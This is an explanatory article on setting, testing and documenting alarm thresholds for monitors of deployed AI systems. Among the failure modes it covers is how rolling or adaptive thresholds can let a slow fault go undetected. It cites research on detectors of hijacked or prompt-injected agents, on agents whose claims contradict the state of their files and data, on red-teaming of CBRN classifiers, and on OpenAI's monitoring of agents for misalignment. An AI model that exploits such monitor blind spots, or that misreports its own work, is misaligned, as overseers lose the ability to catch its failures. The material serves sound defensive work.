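Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, introduced a rule that can adjust the threshold after every case. They developed it for predictions, such as a range for tomorrow's stock volatility, and *Adaptive Conformal Anomaly Detection with Time Series Foundation Models for Signal Monitoring* (2026) applies adaptive conformal thresholds to anomaly alarms. The rule replaces the fixed target α with a working level α_t, and puts the threshold at the (1 − α_t) quantile of the calibration scores. After each case, it updates the level:

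α_{t+1} = α_t + γ(α − err_t).

For a monitor, err_t is 1 if case t raised an alarm and 0 otherwise. The step size γ controls how fast the level moves. Gibbs and Candès used 0.005 with a target of 10%. The table uses the same step size with a 1% target and calibration scores that follow N(0,1).

| Response | Working level | Threshold | Alarm? | Next working level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000% | 2.33 | No | 1.005% |
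| 2 | 1.005% | 2.32 | Yes | 0.510% |
| 3 | 0.510% | 2.57 | Yes | 0.015% |
| 4 | 0.015% | 3.62 | Yes | −0.480% |

When the working level falls below zero, the threshold becomes infinite and nothing can raise an alarm. Each quiet response adds 0.005 percentage points to the level, so the monitor is off for about 96 responses. A step size of 0.0005 would make the threshold much steadier, since each alarm would lower the level by only 0.05 points, but the threshold would take about ten times as long to follow a real change.

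Gibbs and Candès prove that after T cases, the share that raised an alarm differs from α by at most

(max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (Tγ).

With the values in the table, the bound is 199/T. After 50,000 responses, the alarm rate must therefore be between 0.6% and 1.4%, even if new cases don't resemble old ones.

However, *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes this guarantee as weaker than the usual one because it holds only on average over the whole stream. The false alarms could all come on one day or from one traffic group. A monitor that ignored the scores and flagged every hundredth response would also have a long-run alarm rate of 1%.

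The rule has another problem when applied to a monitor, because an alarm may be correct, whereas a prediction that misses the true value is always an error. The rule controls the rate of all alarms, including correct ones. If 5% of responses start to fail, the rule raises the threshold until only 1% of all responses trigger alarms, so the monitor catches at most a fifth of the failures. To control only false alarms, the operator would have to update the level using only cases that a reviewer had confirmed as healthy.

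*Practical Advantages of Online Conformal Prediction for Data Streams* (2026) describes later versions that combine several step sizes, shrink the step over time or treat the threshold as a feedback controller. *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* (2026) notes that if the data do not change, shrinking the step at a suitable rate lets the threshold settle at the right quantile. But the alarm rate alone cannot distinguish a failure from a healthy new use.

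### How a slow failure becomes normal

Suppose a chat service develops a fault that worsens slowly. Scores start with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the mean rises by 0.1 a week for 40 weeks. The mean then stays at 4, the same as for faulty chat in the earlier examples. The table compares a fixed threshold of 2.33 with two thresholds that the operator recalculates every week for a 1% target. One uses the preceding eight weeks, and the other skips the latest four weeks and uses the eight before them.

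| Week | Mean score | Flagged by fixed threshold | Flagged by rolling threshold | Flagged by delayed threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0 | 9% | 2.6% | 6.0% |
| 20 | 2.0 | 37% | 2.6% | 6.2% |
| 40 | 4.0 | 95% | 2.6% | 6.2% |
| 52 | 4.0 | 95% | 1.0% | 1.0% |

The rolling threshold stays about 1.9 above the current mean, so the alarm rate never rises above 2.6%, even when the service is failing badly. The delay makes the fault easier to notice, but only while scores are rising. By week 52, both windows contain only faulty responses, and the monitor treats them as healthy.

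Helm and colleagues prove that, under rolling limits, the chance of an alarm returns to its normal value one window length after a sudden lasting shift. A monitor that adds up small deviations over time, as Dubey's agent monitor does, has the same problem if it measures them from a rolling baseline.

Adaptive conformal inference would hide the fault even more thoroughly. If the calibration set were 1,000 scores from before the fault, most responses in week 40 would score higher than all of them. The monitor would raise an alarm, then pass about 99 responses before raising another, which would keep its alarm rate at the intended 1%. Dubey and Huo raise the same objection, that adaptive thresholds keep adjusting during a harmful shift and therefore give no sign of it.

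### Fixed baselines, test prompts and human review

An operator can keep the original, fixed threshold alongside the moving one. The moving threshold triggers alarms on individual responses, and the operator tracks the share of traffic that exceeds the fixed one. In the example, that share reaches 3.4% by week 5, which is easy to see in a week's traffic.

If a model keeps learning after deployment, monitoring it may require a frozen copy, because the live model can adapt to a shift before the alarm goes off. *The Premise Is the Problem* (2026) describes this in time-series forecasting. After a shift, an adapting model's errors rose, but in most of the data streams they returned to near or below normal within about 200 steps. A monitor that checked every 96 steps would record at most one raised score. A frozen copy's errors stayed at 14 to 17 times their normal level for 2,000 steps. *The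 Blind Spot Paradox* (2026) reports the same problem with adaptive classifiers. At one alarm setting, larger jumps in error were more likely to go undetected because the classifier adapted first.

A fault and a legitimate new use can both push scores past a fixed baseline. To help tell them apart, the operator can run a fixed set of test prompts every day or week with the production settings. If the test scores shift, something in the model, system prompt or tools has changed. If only the live scores shift, the traffic has probably changed, although the cause could also be a failure on a kind of request that the test set lacks.

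Reusing prompts each week makes small changes easier to see. Suppose scores have a standard deviation of 1 across prompts but only 0.3 when the model answers the same prompt repeatedly. With 200 fixed prompts, the difference between two weekly averages has a standard error of 0.03. With 200 new prompts each week, it would be more than 0.1, so a shift of 0.1 would be hard to distinguish from chance.

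The test set should include questions whose correct answers change. Helm and colleagues asked their agents the same 50 questions at every step. Forty had permanent answers, and the answers to the other ten changed over time. Agents that never replaced old memories remained nearly perfect on the first 40, but their accuracy on the other ten fell to about 20%.

Before raising the threshold, someone should read a random sample of the responses that score between the old threshold and the new one, because these would stop raising alarms. If a sample of 50 contains no failures, the failure rate among all responses in that range is probably below 6%, at 95% confidence. If the sample does contain failures, the operator should fix the fault or improve the score instead of raising the threshold.

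Leaving out all flagged responses without reviewing them causes the opposite problem. Suppose the operator recalculates a 1% threshold every week from only the responses that did not raise an alarm the week before. Each update cuts off another 1% of the remaining healthy scores. After ten updates, the false alarm rate is 1 − 0.99¹¹, or 10.5%. Reviewers therefore need to put healthy responses that raised alarms back into the calibration set.

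Frequent updates also weaken guarantees about individual thresholds. If each of 100 independent thresholds has a 5% chance of exceeding its target rate, Dubey and Huo calculate a 99.4% chance that at least one does. Dividing the 5% equally among the 100 thresholds keeps the chance that any of them exceeds its target below 5%, but each threshold then needs more data. For a 1% false alarm target, the minimum rises from 299 to 757 examples per threshold.

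Xie recommends suspending old guarantees after an abrupt change and rebuilding them for the new conditions. In the meantime, the operator can switch to a fallback, send more cases to human reviewers or turn off the affected feature.

### Checking repeatedly for a change

The operator also needs a rule for deciding when scores have changed enough to investigate. An alarm from this rule concerns the whole deployment, not one response, and repeated checks make a false alarm more likely. If a weekly test has a 1% false alarm rate and the weeks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 41%.

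*Monitoring a deployed system for drift*, a tutorial for the statistics library glide, simulates a chatbot whose true hallucination rate stays at 28% for 50 weeks. The alarm should go off only if the rate exceeds 30%. Testing each week's data separately raised four false alarms. A sequential test, which accounts for repeated checks, raised none, even at a lenient 70% confidence level.

Some sequential tests work like a series of bets against the claim that nothing has changed. Liu, Prinster and Orabona (2026), in *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times*, explain the method. The test starts with a balance of 1 and bets on where each new score will rank among a fixed set of healthy scores. In a simple version, the balance after each score changes by a factor of

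1 + η(p − 1/2),

where p is the share of healthy scores at or below the new one and η is the size of the bet, which the test must choose before seeing the score. If nothing has changed, p averages 1/2 and the balance has no tendency to grow. A result called Ville's inequality then limits the chance that it ever reaches 1/α to α. For a 5% chance of a false alarm over the whole deployment, the test raises an alarm when the balance reaches 20. With η = 1, nine scores in a row at the 90th percentile would be enough, since 1.4⁹ is 20.7.

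A finite set of healthy scores gives only approximate ranks, so the test needs a safety margin. With 1,000 scores and 95% confidence, a standard margin is 0.043. A change that moves the average rank by less than this, for example from 0.50 to 0.53, may never raise an alarm. With 10,000 scores, the margin falls to 0.014. The set has to stay fixed, because adding new scores would gradually make the changed scores look typical.

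Classical methods often control the average time until a false alarm instead, which allows one to happen eventually. In Dubey and Huo's simulations, classical thresholds tuned for a 5% chance of a false alarm within 5,000 queries had a 19% to 27% chance of one within 20,000. But protection over an unlimited period means detection must take longer when the change comes later. Liu and colleagues prove that some such delay is unavoidable, though with their method it grows only with the logarithm of the time before the change. On synthetic data and distorted images, their test detected the change two to five times faster than earlier tests when it came after 4,000 to 8,000 normal cases.

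### Changed inputs and worse performance

A test on scores can detect a real but harmless change. When Dubey and Huo altered the scores without changing which answers were correct, a test for changed scores raised an alarm in up to 96.9% of runs, while a test that counted wrong answers did so in 0.3%. An alarm about changed inputs is therefore a reason to check whether the calibration set still matches the traffic, but it does not show that the model has got worse.

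Input monitors can also miss real deterioration. *Label-Free Performance Monitoring of Wireless Foundation Models* (2026) compares a monitor of changes in the input with one that estimates the model's error, using models that process radio signals. Both monitors had a 5% false alarm target. The input monitor flagged 38% of periods in which the model's error had risen by at least half, and 31% of periods in which the error had hardly changed. The error monitor flagged 82% and 9%, respectively. Averaging over five periods improved the error monitor's rates to 96% and 8%, but raised the input monitor's rate to 53% for periods with little change in error.

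Measuring performance usually requires people to check answers, which is expensive. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) reduces the cost by combining a few human labels with many from another model, the judge. Suppose the judge marks 30% of a large batch of answers as wrong. On a random sample that people also checked, the judge marks 30% as wrong and the people mark 20%. The judge overstates the error rate by 10 percentage points, so the corrected estimate for the batch is 20%. A poor judge makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it.

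The method averages these estimates since launch and calculates a lower confidence bound that stays valid however often the operator checks it. It raises an alarm when this bound exceeds an upper bound on the original error rate plus a tolerance. This keeps the chance of ever raising a false alarm below a chosen limit and requires no assumptions about how the traffic changes. Zhang and colleagues generally set this limit at 25%, which is lenient for a monitor whose alarms could lead an operator to retrain or replace the model.

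They tested it on a small language model that answered questions, with one human label and 15 unlabelled cases at each step. From step 200, they introduced questions the model could not answer. The average error rate passed the tolerated level at step 280. The alarm came at about step 500, compared with 530 for a method that used only the human labels, so the unlabelled cases shortened the delay from about 250 steps to 220. Stronger judges helped more: the average alarm time ranged from step 509 with the weakest judge to step 450 with the strongest.

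Slow deterioration can take a long time to confirm. In a second simulation by glide, which implements the same method, the hallucination rate starts to rise after week 15 and the alarm comes in week 38. By then the weekly rate has risen from 28% to about 55%.

Averaging from launch adds to the delay because a long healthy period dilutes a later failure. If the error rate jumps by 20 points and the tolerance is 5 points, the average takes 67 steps to exceed the tolerance after 200 healthy steps, and 667 after 2,000. An operator could restart the average at every model update, but each restart needs its own share of the false alarm limit and discards earlier evidence. In a simulation by Dubey and Huo with an update every 100 queries, betting tests that restarted at each update detected at most 4.5% of harmful changes, while one that never restarted detected 99.9%.

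## Testing a threshold and weighing its two errors

The calibration examples cannot show how well a threshold works, because the operator chose the threshold to fit them. The operator needs to measure false alarms on later normal traffic and detection on known failures.

### Replaying later traffic

To estimate the realised false alarm rate, the operator applies the fixed threshold to a random sample of traffic from after the calibration period. Suppose the operator of the chat and coding service replays 7,000 chat and 3,000 coding responses from a later week. With the group thresholds of 2.33 and 3.83, about 70 chat and 30 coding responses should raise an alarm. Someone has to read these 100, because a few may be real failures. The other 9,900 need no review, since failures among them are too rare to change the estimate much.

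If the counts are exactly 70 and 30, the 95% confidence interval is 0.8% to 1.3% for chat and 0.7% to 1.4% for coding. The pooled threshold would also raise about 100 false alarms in this replay, nearly all of them on coding, so the operator has to report each group separately.

The replay sample needs to be as varied as real traffic. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, found that a test for shifts in a classifier's scores raised 5.4 times as many false alarms on mixed production traffic unless it was recalibrated on representative traffic. A replay sample can also be used for only one test. If the operator adjusts the threshold after seeing the result, the sample has become calibration data, and the new threshold must be tested on a fresh sample.

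### Inserting faults

In a service with 100 faulty responses per million, a sample of 10,000 contains about one. The operator therefore has to create failures, for example by corrupting a tool's output or making the retrieval system return the wrong document, and then run ordinary requests. If the score uses token probabilities, the model has to generate the faulty response itself, so editing finished text is not enough.

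Each faulty case should have a clean counterpart. In *Evidence-First Agentic Verification*, Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues (2026) built 637 such pairs from the work of a personal-assistant agent, covering 13 kinds of fault. They scored each verifier by its detection rate on the faulty versions minus its false alarm rate on the clean ones. Autorubric, a judge that reads only the agent's final response, flagged 51% of the faulty versions and 68% of the clean ones, which is worse than flagging at random. Their own verifier, Sauron, flagged 97% of the faulty versions and 2% of the clean ones.

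An average over all faults can hide a complete failure on one kind of fault. When Autorubric could also read the record of the agent's actions, it caught 84% of faults and flagged 13% of clean versions. But on cases where the agent's claims contradicted the state of its files and data, its detection rate was 94 percentage points below its false alarm rate. Results for each kind of fault are less precise because each had only 49 pairs. Even if a monitor caught all 49 faults, its true detection rate could be as low as 94%, at 95% confidence.

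The tester also has to check that each fault took effect, or a fault that never happened will count as a missed anomaly. In *When Agentic Executions Fail*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) inserted ten kinds of fault into five agent systems and compared each run with a fault-free run on the same input. A loop, for instance, counted only if it produced at least three identical tool calls. Delayed messages between agents were hard to confirm. They added a delay of about 15 seconds, but the measured time ranged from 3 seconds shorter than in the fault-free run to 26 seconds longer, because the receiving agent's working time varied so much.

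Zhang and colleagues then asked language models for the three most likely diagnoses of each run. The strongest model, DeepSeek-v4-pro, included the right fault for 24 of 25 failed tools but only 1 of 25 bypassed guardrails, where the system let through a request it should have blocked. A single detection rate for this model would depend mostly on how many faults of each kind the test contained.

The chance of an alarm also depends on the fault's strength. In the three-group example, the fault raises the average chat score by 4. The table shows how often weaker versions of it would raise an alarm.

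| Rise in average chat score | Caught with pooled threshold (3.35) | Caught with chat threshold (2.33) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9% | 37% |
| 3 | 36% | 75% |
| 4 | 74% | 95% |

Testers must also insert faults into each traffic group. With the pooled threshold, a tester who inserted faults only into coding requests would report a detection rate of 98%, even though the monitor catches only 74% of faults in chat, which makes up most of the traffic. Each group also needs enough faults for a useful estimate. If the monitor catches 19 out of 20 faults, the 95% confidence interval for its detection rate runs from 76% to 99%. If it catches 190 out of 200, the interval narrows to 91% to 97%.

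### Known faults and new ones

A high detection rate on inserted faults is weak evidence that a monitor will catch failures nobody thought to insert. Wu (2026), in *Mechanizing the User's Eye*, describes a monitor that checks an agent system's daily output for fluent but false content, such as an analysis of a "crisis" that the system had invented from an error page. The monitor's fixed rules, which came from past incidents, caught all six known cases in a test and none of the four cases that no rule covered. When Wu switched off the rule for each known case, the monitor missed that case, which confirmed that the rules were responsible for the detections.

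Learned detectors have the same weakness. Akinrele and Gowda (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, trained a classifier to detect attacks in prompts. At a 1% false alarm rate, it caught 74% of attacks from the sources it was trained on and 34% from new sources. They set the threshold separately on each test set to give that 1% rate, so detection fell because the classifier's scores separated attacks from benign prompts less well, not because the threshold was badly placed. The 74% is uncertain because each test set from the original sources had only about 40 benign prompts, too few to measure a 1% rate.

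Inserted faults can also contain accidental clues. Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, trained detectors on AgentDrift, a set of synthetic agent runs, and tested them on recorded runs from AgentDojo. None did better than chance, although one type of detector had an AUROC of 0.996 when trained and tested within AgentDojo. In both sets, surface features such as fixed attack phrases were enough to separate attacks from normal runs. An operator can reduce this problem by varying how each fault looks, keeping some kinds of fault out of development, and reporting the detection rates for those kinds separately.

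### Trial runs

In a trial run, or shadow deployment, the monitor scores live traffic and logs its alarms, but nobody acts on them. A trial run can reveal problems that a replay misses, because the monitor runs on the real system.

Wu's monitor raised a false alarm on its first production run because a rule against repeated filler text flagged about ten sources that legitimately repeated the same star-rating field. The alarm would have come back every day had Wu not corrected the rule. After the correction, the monitor raised no alarms in a 26-day trial. If the days are independent, the trial shows with 95% confidence only that false alarms occur on at most 11% of days.

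Wu set three conditions in advance for turning the alarms on: no uncorrected pattern of false alarms, either a confirmed detection or a quiet trial, and almost no cost on quiet days. Setting the conditions first keeps the people who built a monitor from reading the results in its favour. Over the next 12 days of live operation, the monitor again raised no alarms. Wu therefore reported its precision, the share of alarms that are correct, as undefined rather than 100%.

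Preparing for the switch also exposed two faults in the monitor. The setting meant to turn on the alarms never reached the program, so the alarms would have stayed off. Automated tests had also been adding about three fake failures a day to the production records for about two months. An operator who draws calibration or replay data from such records has to remove the test entries first.

A trial run gives a false alarm rate but not a detection rate, because nobody knows how many failures went unnoticed. Inserting a few known faults during the trial at least shows whether an alarm reaches the people who should receive it.

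### A second check on each alarm

An operator can set a lower threshold if a more accurate check follows it. Suppose a first threshold of 1.64 flags 5% of healthy chat and catches 99% of faulty chat. A second model examines only the flagged responses, and flags 1% of the healthy ones and 95% of the faulty ones. If the two checks make unrelated errors, the final false alarm rate is 5% × 1%, or 0.05%, and the detection rate is 94%. To get the same false alarm rate from the original score alone, the operator would need a threshold of 3.29, which would catch only 76% of faulty chat.

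The errors are often related, though. Healthy responses that cross the first threshold are unusual, so the second model may be more likely to flag them too. If it flags 10% of them instead of 1%, the final false alarm rate is 0.5%, ten times higher. The operator therefore has to measure both error rates on the whole system, because multiplying rates from separate tests can give the wrong answer.

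In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) measured false alarms from such a system in a trial at Anthropic. The system blocks attempts to get help from Claude models with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A probe that takes little compute reads the model's hidden states during every exchange. If its score passes a threshold, a separate classifier, fine-tuned from the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, also scores the exchange. The final score gives 55% of the weight to the probe and 45% to the classifier, so the two stages are not independent.

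The trial ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5's production traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second-stage classifier, and the whole system flagged 0.05% for refusal, or roughly one in 110 of the exchanges that reached the second stage. The company's first version of these classifiers had refused 0.38%. The 0.05% includes any correct refusals, so the share of traffic refused by mistake is at most 0.05%.

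The trial could not measure how many attacks got through, so Cunningham and colleagues had testers try to break the system. The testers found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts.

In the same work, Cunningham and colleagues set thresholds for two earlier single-stage designs to refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations. In production, these designs refused 0.073% and 0.038%. The thresholds set on WildChat were too high for this traffic, and the operator could have lowered them to catch more attacks within the same 0.1% budget.

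### From rates to workload

Suppose the chat and coding service handles 1,000,000 requests a day, and 100 chat responses are faulty. The table applies the thresholds from the earlier examples.

| Threshold | False alarms a day | Failures caught | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat only (2.33) | 68,300 | 95 | 0.14% |
| Deployment mix (3.35) | 10,000 | 74 | 0.7% |
| Equal thirds (5.88) | 2 | 3 | about 60% |
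| Group thresholds (2.33 and 3.83) | 10,000 | 95 | 0.9% |

At three minutes per alarm, reviewers would need 500 hours a day to check 10,000 false alarms. The equal-thirds threshold has by far the best precision and creates almost no work for reviewers, but it misses 97 of the 100 failures, so precision alone is a bad basis for choosing a threshold.

Precision depends on the base rate π, the share of all cases that are failures:

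precision = πD / (πD + (1 − π)F),

where D is the detection rate and F the false alarm rate. With a 95% detection rate and a 1% false alarm rate, precision is 99% if half the cases are failures, 49% if 1% are, and 0.9% if one in 10,000 is.

Published tests usually contain far more failures than real traffic does. Abbasi and colleagues looked at 11 evaluations of detectors for hijacked or misbehaving agents and found that attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test sets that also contained normal cases. One of their own detectors had an AUROC of 0.879, but at a 2% attack rate its precision was 7.6%, or about 12 false alarms for every correct one. Changing only the share of normal runs that resemble attacks moved precision between 3.9% and 11.7%.

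*HALLMARK* (2026) reports a similar result for models that detect made-up citations. If 2% of citations are made up, about 24 of every 25 that GPT-5.1 flags are genuine. Both error rates stay the same when the base rate changes, so a benchmark can still show which tool is better, but its precision figure does not carry over to deployment.

### Choosing a threshold by cost

If the operator can put a price on each error, the best threshold minimises

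R · N₀ · F(τ) + M · N₁ · (1 − D(τ)),

where R is the cost of a false alarm, M the cost of a missed failure, and N₀ and N₁ the numbers of normal and faulty cases. Kramár and colleagues' weighted rule for the Gemini probes works in a similar way.

*From Correlation to Cause* (2026) gives example prices for a system that drafts replies to customers. A missed error costs $50 and an unnecessary review costs $0.42, so one missed error costs as much as 119 false alarms. At the assumed error rate of 2%, even reviewing every draft would be worthwhile, because the unnecessary reviews would cost $412 per 1,000 drafts, while letting all the errors through would cost $1,000.

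The chat service has a much lower base rate, with 100 failures among 700,000 responses. At the same prices, reviewing every healthy response would cost $294,000 a day to prevent $5,000 in losses. The best chat threshold is 3.02, which raises about 890 false alarms, catches 84 failures and costs about $1,190 a day. Lowering it to 2.33 would catch 12 more failures but add about 6,100 false alarms. That is more than 500 false alarms for each extra failure caught, when at most 119 would be worth paying for, and the total cost would rise to about $3,180 a day.

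The table shows how the best chat threshold changes with the number of failures.

| Faulty chat responses a day | Best threshold | False alarms a day | Share of failures caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.59 | 110 | 66% |
| 100 | 3.02 | 890 | 84% |
| 1,000 | 2.44 | 5,100 | 94% |

Human reviewers can dismiss a false alarm, but an automatic response may do damage. Theron (2026), in *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens*, tested one such response on four language models solving mathematics problems. At a chosen step, Theron inserted a note giving the model's confidence as only 10%, which made it more likely to go back and look for a mistake. This helped after a real error but sometimes led the model to abandon sound reasoning. Intervening improves results overall only if the monitor's precision exceeds

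harm on sound cases / (benefit on errors + harm on sound cases).

For Llama-3.1-8B, the note raised the share of correct answers by 10.2 percentage points after an error and lowered it by 13.0 points after sound steps, so the monitor would need a precision above 56% for the note to improve accuracy overall. Across the four models and two prompting methods, the minimum precision ranged from 20.5% to 81.4%. A monitor with 1% precision could still be useful if people review its alarms, but automatic corrections of this kind would make the answers worse.

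### Choosing a threshold by review capacity

Operators often cannot estimate the harm of a missed failure, but they know how many alarms their staff can read. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) argues that this capacity sets the false alarm target in practice. When failures are rare, nearly all alarms are false, so a limit on alarms is almost the same as a limit on false alarms.

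Suppose the reviewers can read 500 alarms a day. A pooled threshold would have to rise to 4.46 and would catch 32 of the 100 chat failures. Group thresholds set to the same false alarm rate in each group, about 0.04%, would catch 75 for the same work. Matching thresholds to traffic groups therefore matters even more when reviewers can read fewer alarms.

A fixed budget works badly if failures become common. With 1,000 faulty chat responses a day, these group thresholds would produce about 1,170 alarms. To get back to 500 alarms, the operator would have to raise the chat threshold from 3.34 to about 4.07, which would miss more than half the failures. The cost rule instead lowers the threshold from 3.02 to 2.44. When correct alarms fill the queue, the operator should add reviewers or stop the service instead of raising the threshold.

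Some real monitors send very few cases to people. According to the news report *OpenAI Uses GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents, Revealing Misalignment Risks*, OpenAI's monitor examined tens of millions of internal coding sessions in about five months and sent roughly 1,000 to human reviewers, about seven a day. Many of these came from deliberate tests. Such a small workload is easy to staff, but without a separate detection test, it is unclear whether failures are rare or the threshold is too high.

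### What the documentation should record

A threshold is hard to check or reuse if nobody knows which data produced it. This is a possible record for the invented service.

| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Alarm unit | One response; upper limit only |
| Source and dates | Random sample of logged responses, 1 to 28 September |
| Mix | 70% chat, 30% coding |
| Settings | Model version, system prompt, temperature |
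| Exclusions | Duplicate retries, automated tests, 12 confirmed failures |
| Thresholds | Chat 2.33, coding 3.83; 1% target for each |
| False alarm rate in October replay | Chat 1.0% (0.8% to 1.3%), coding 1.0% (0.7% to 1.4%) |
| Detection rate, 200 inserted faults per group | Chat 95% (91% to 97%), coding 95% (91% to 97%) |
| Not covered | Creative writing, repetition loops |

The sample's dates show whether it covers the service's regular cycles. AWS's *RAIMON01-BP02 Set operational performance baselines and apply methods for drift detection* advises operators to collect production data over a representative period that includes busy and quiet hours and seasonal changes. It also allows a baseline from training data, but these would be a poor source for an alarm threshold unless they resemble current traffic.

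The record should give the reason for each kind of exclusion and the number of examples removed, so that a later reader can check that the operator removed only confirmed failures and invalid entries.

Gao proposes a stricter record for probes, which also includes what the monitor should predict, what information it uses, when it reads the score and the burden each alarm imposes. When Gao applied this record to monitors in four test settings, none had enough evidence to count as a valid alarm policy, although two had an AUROC above 0.93.
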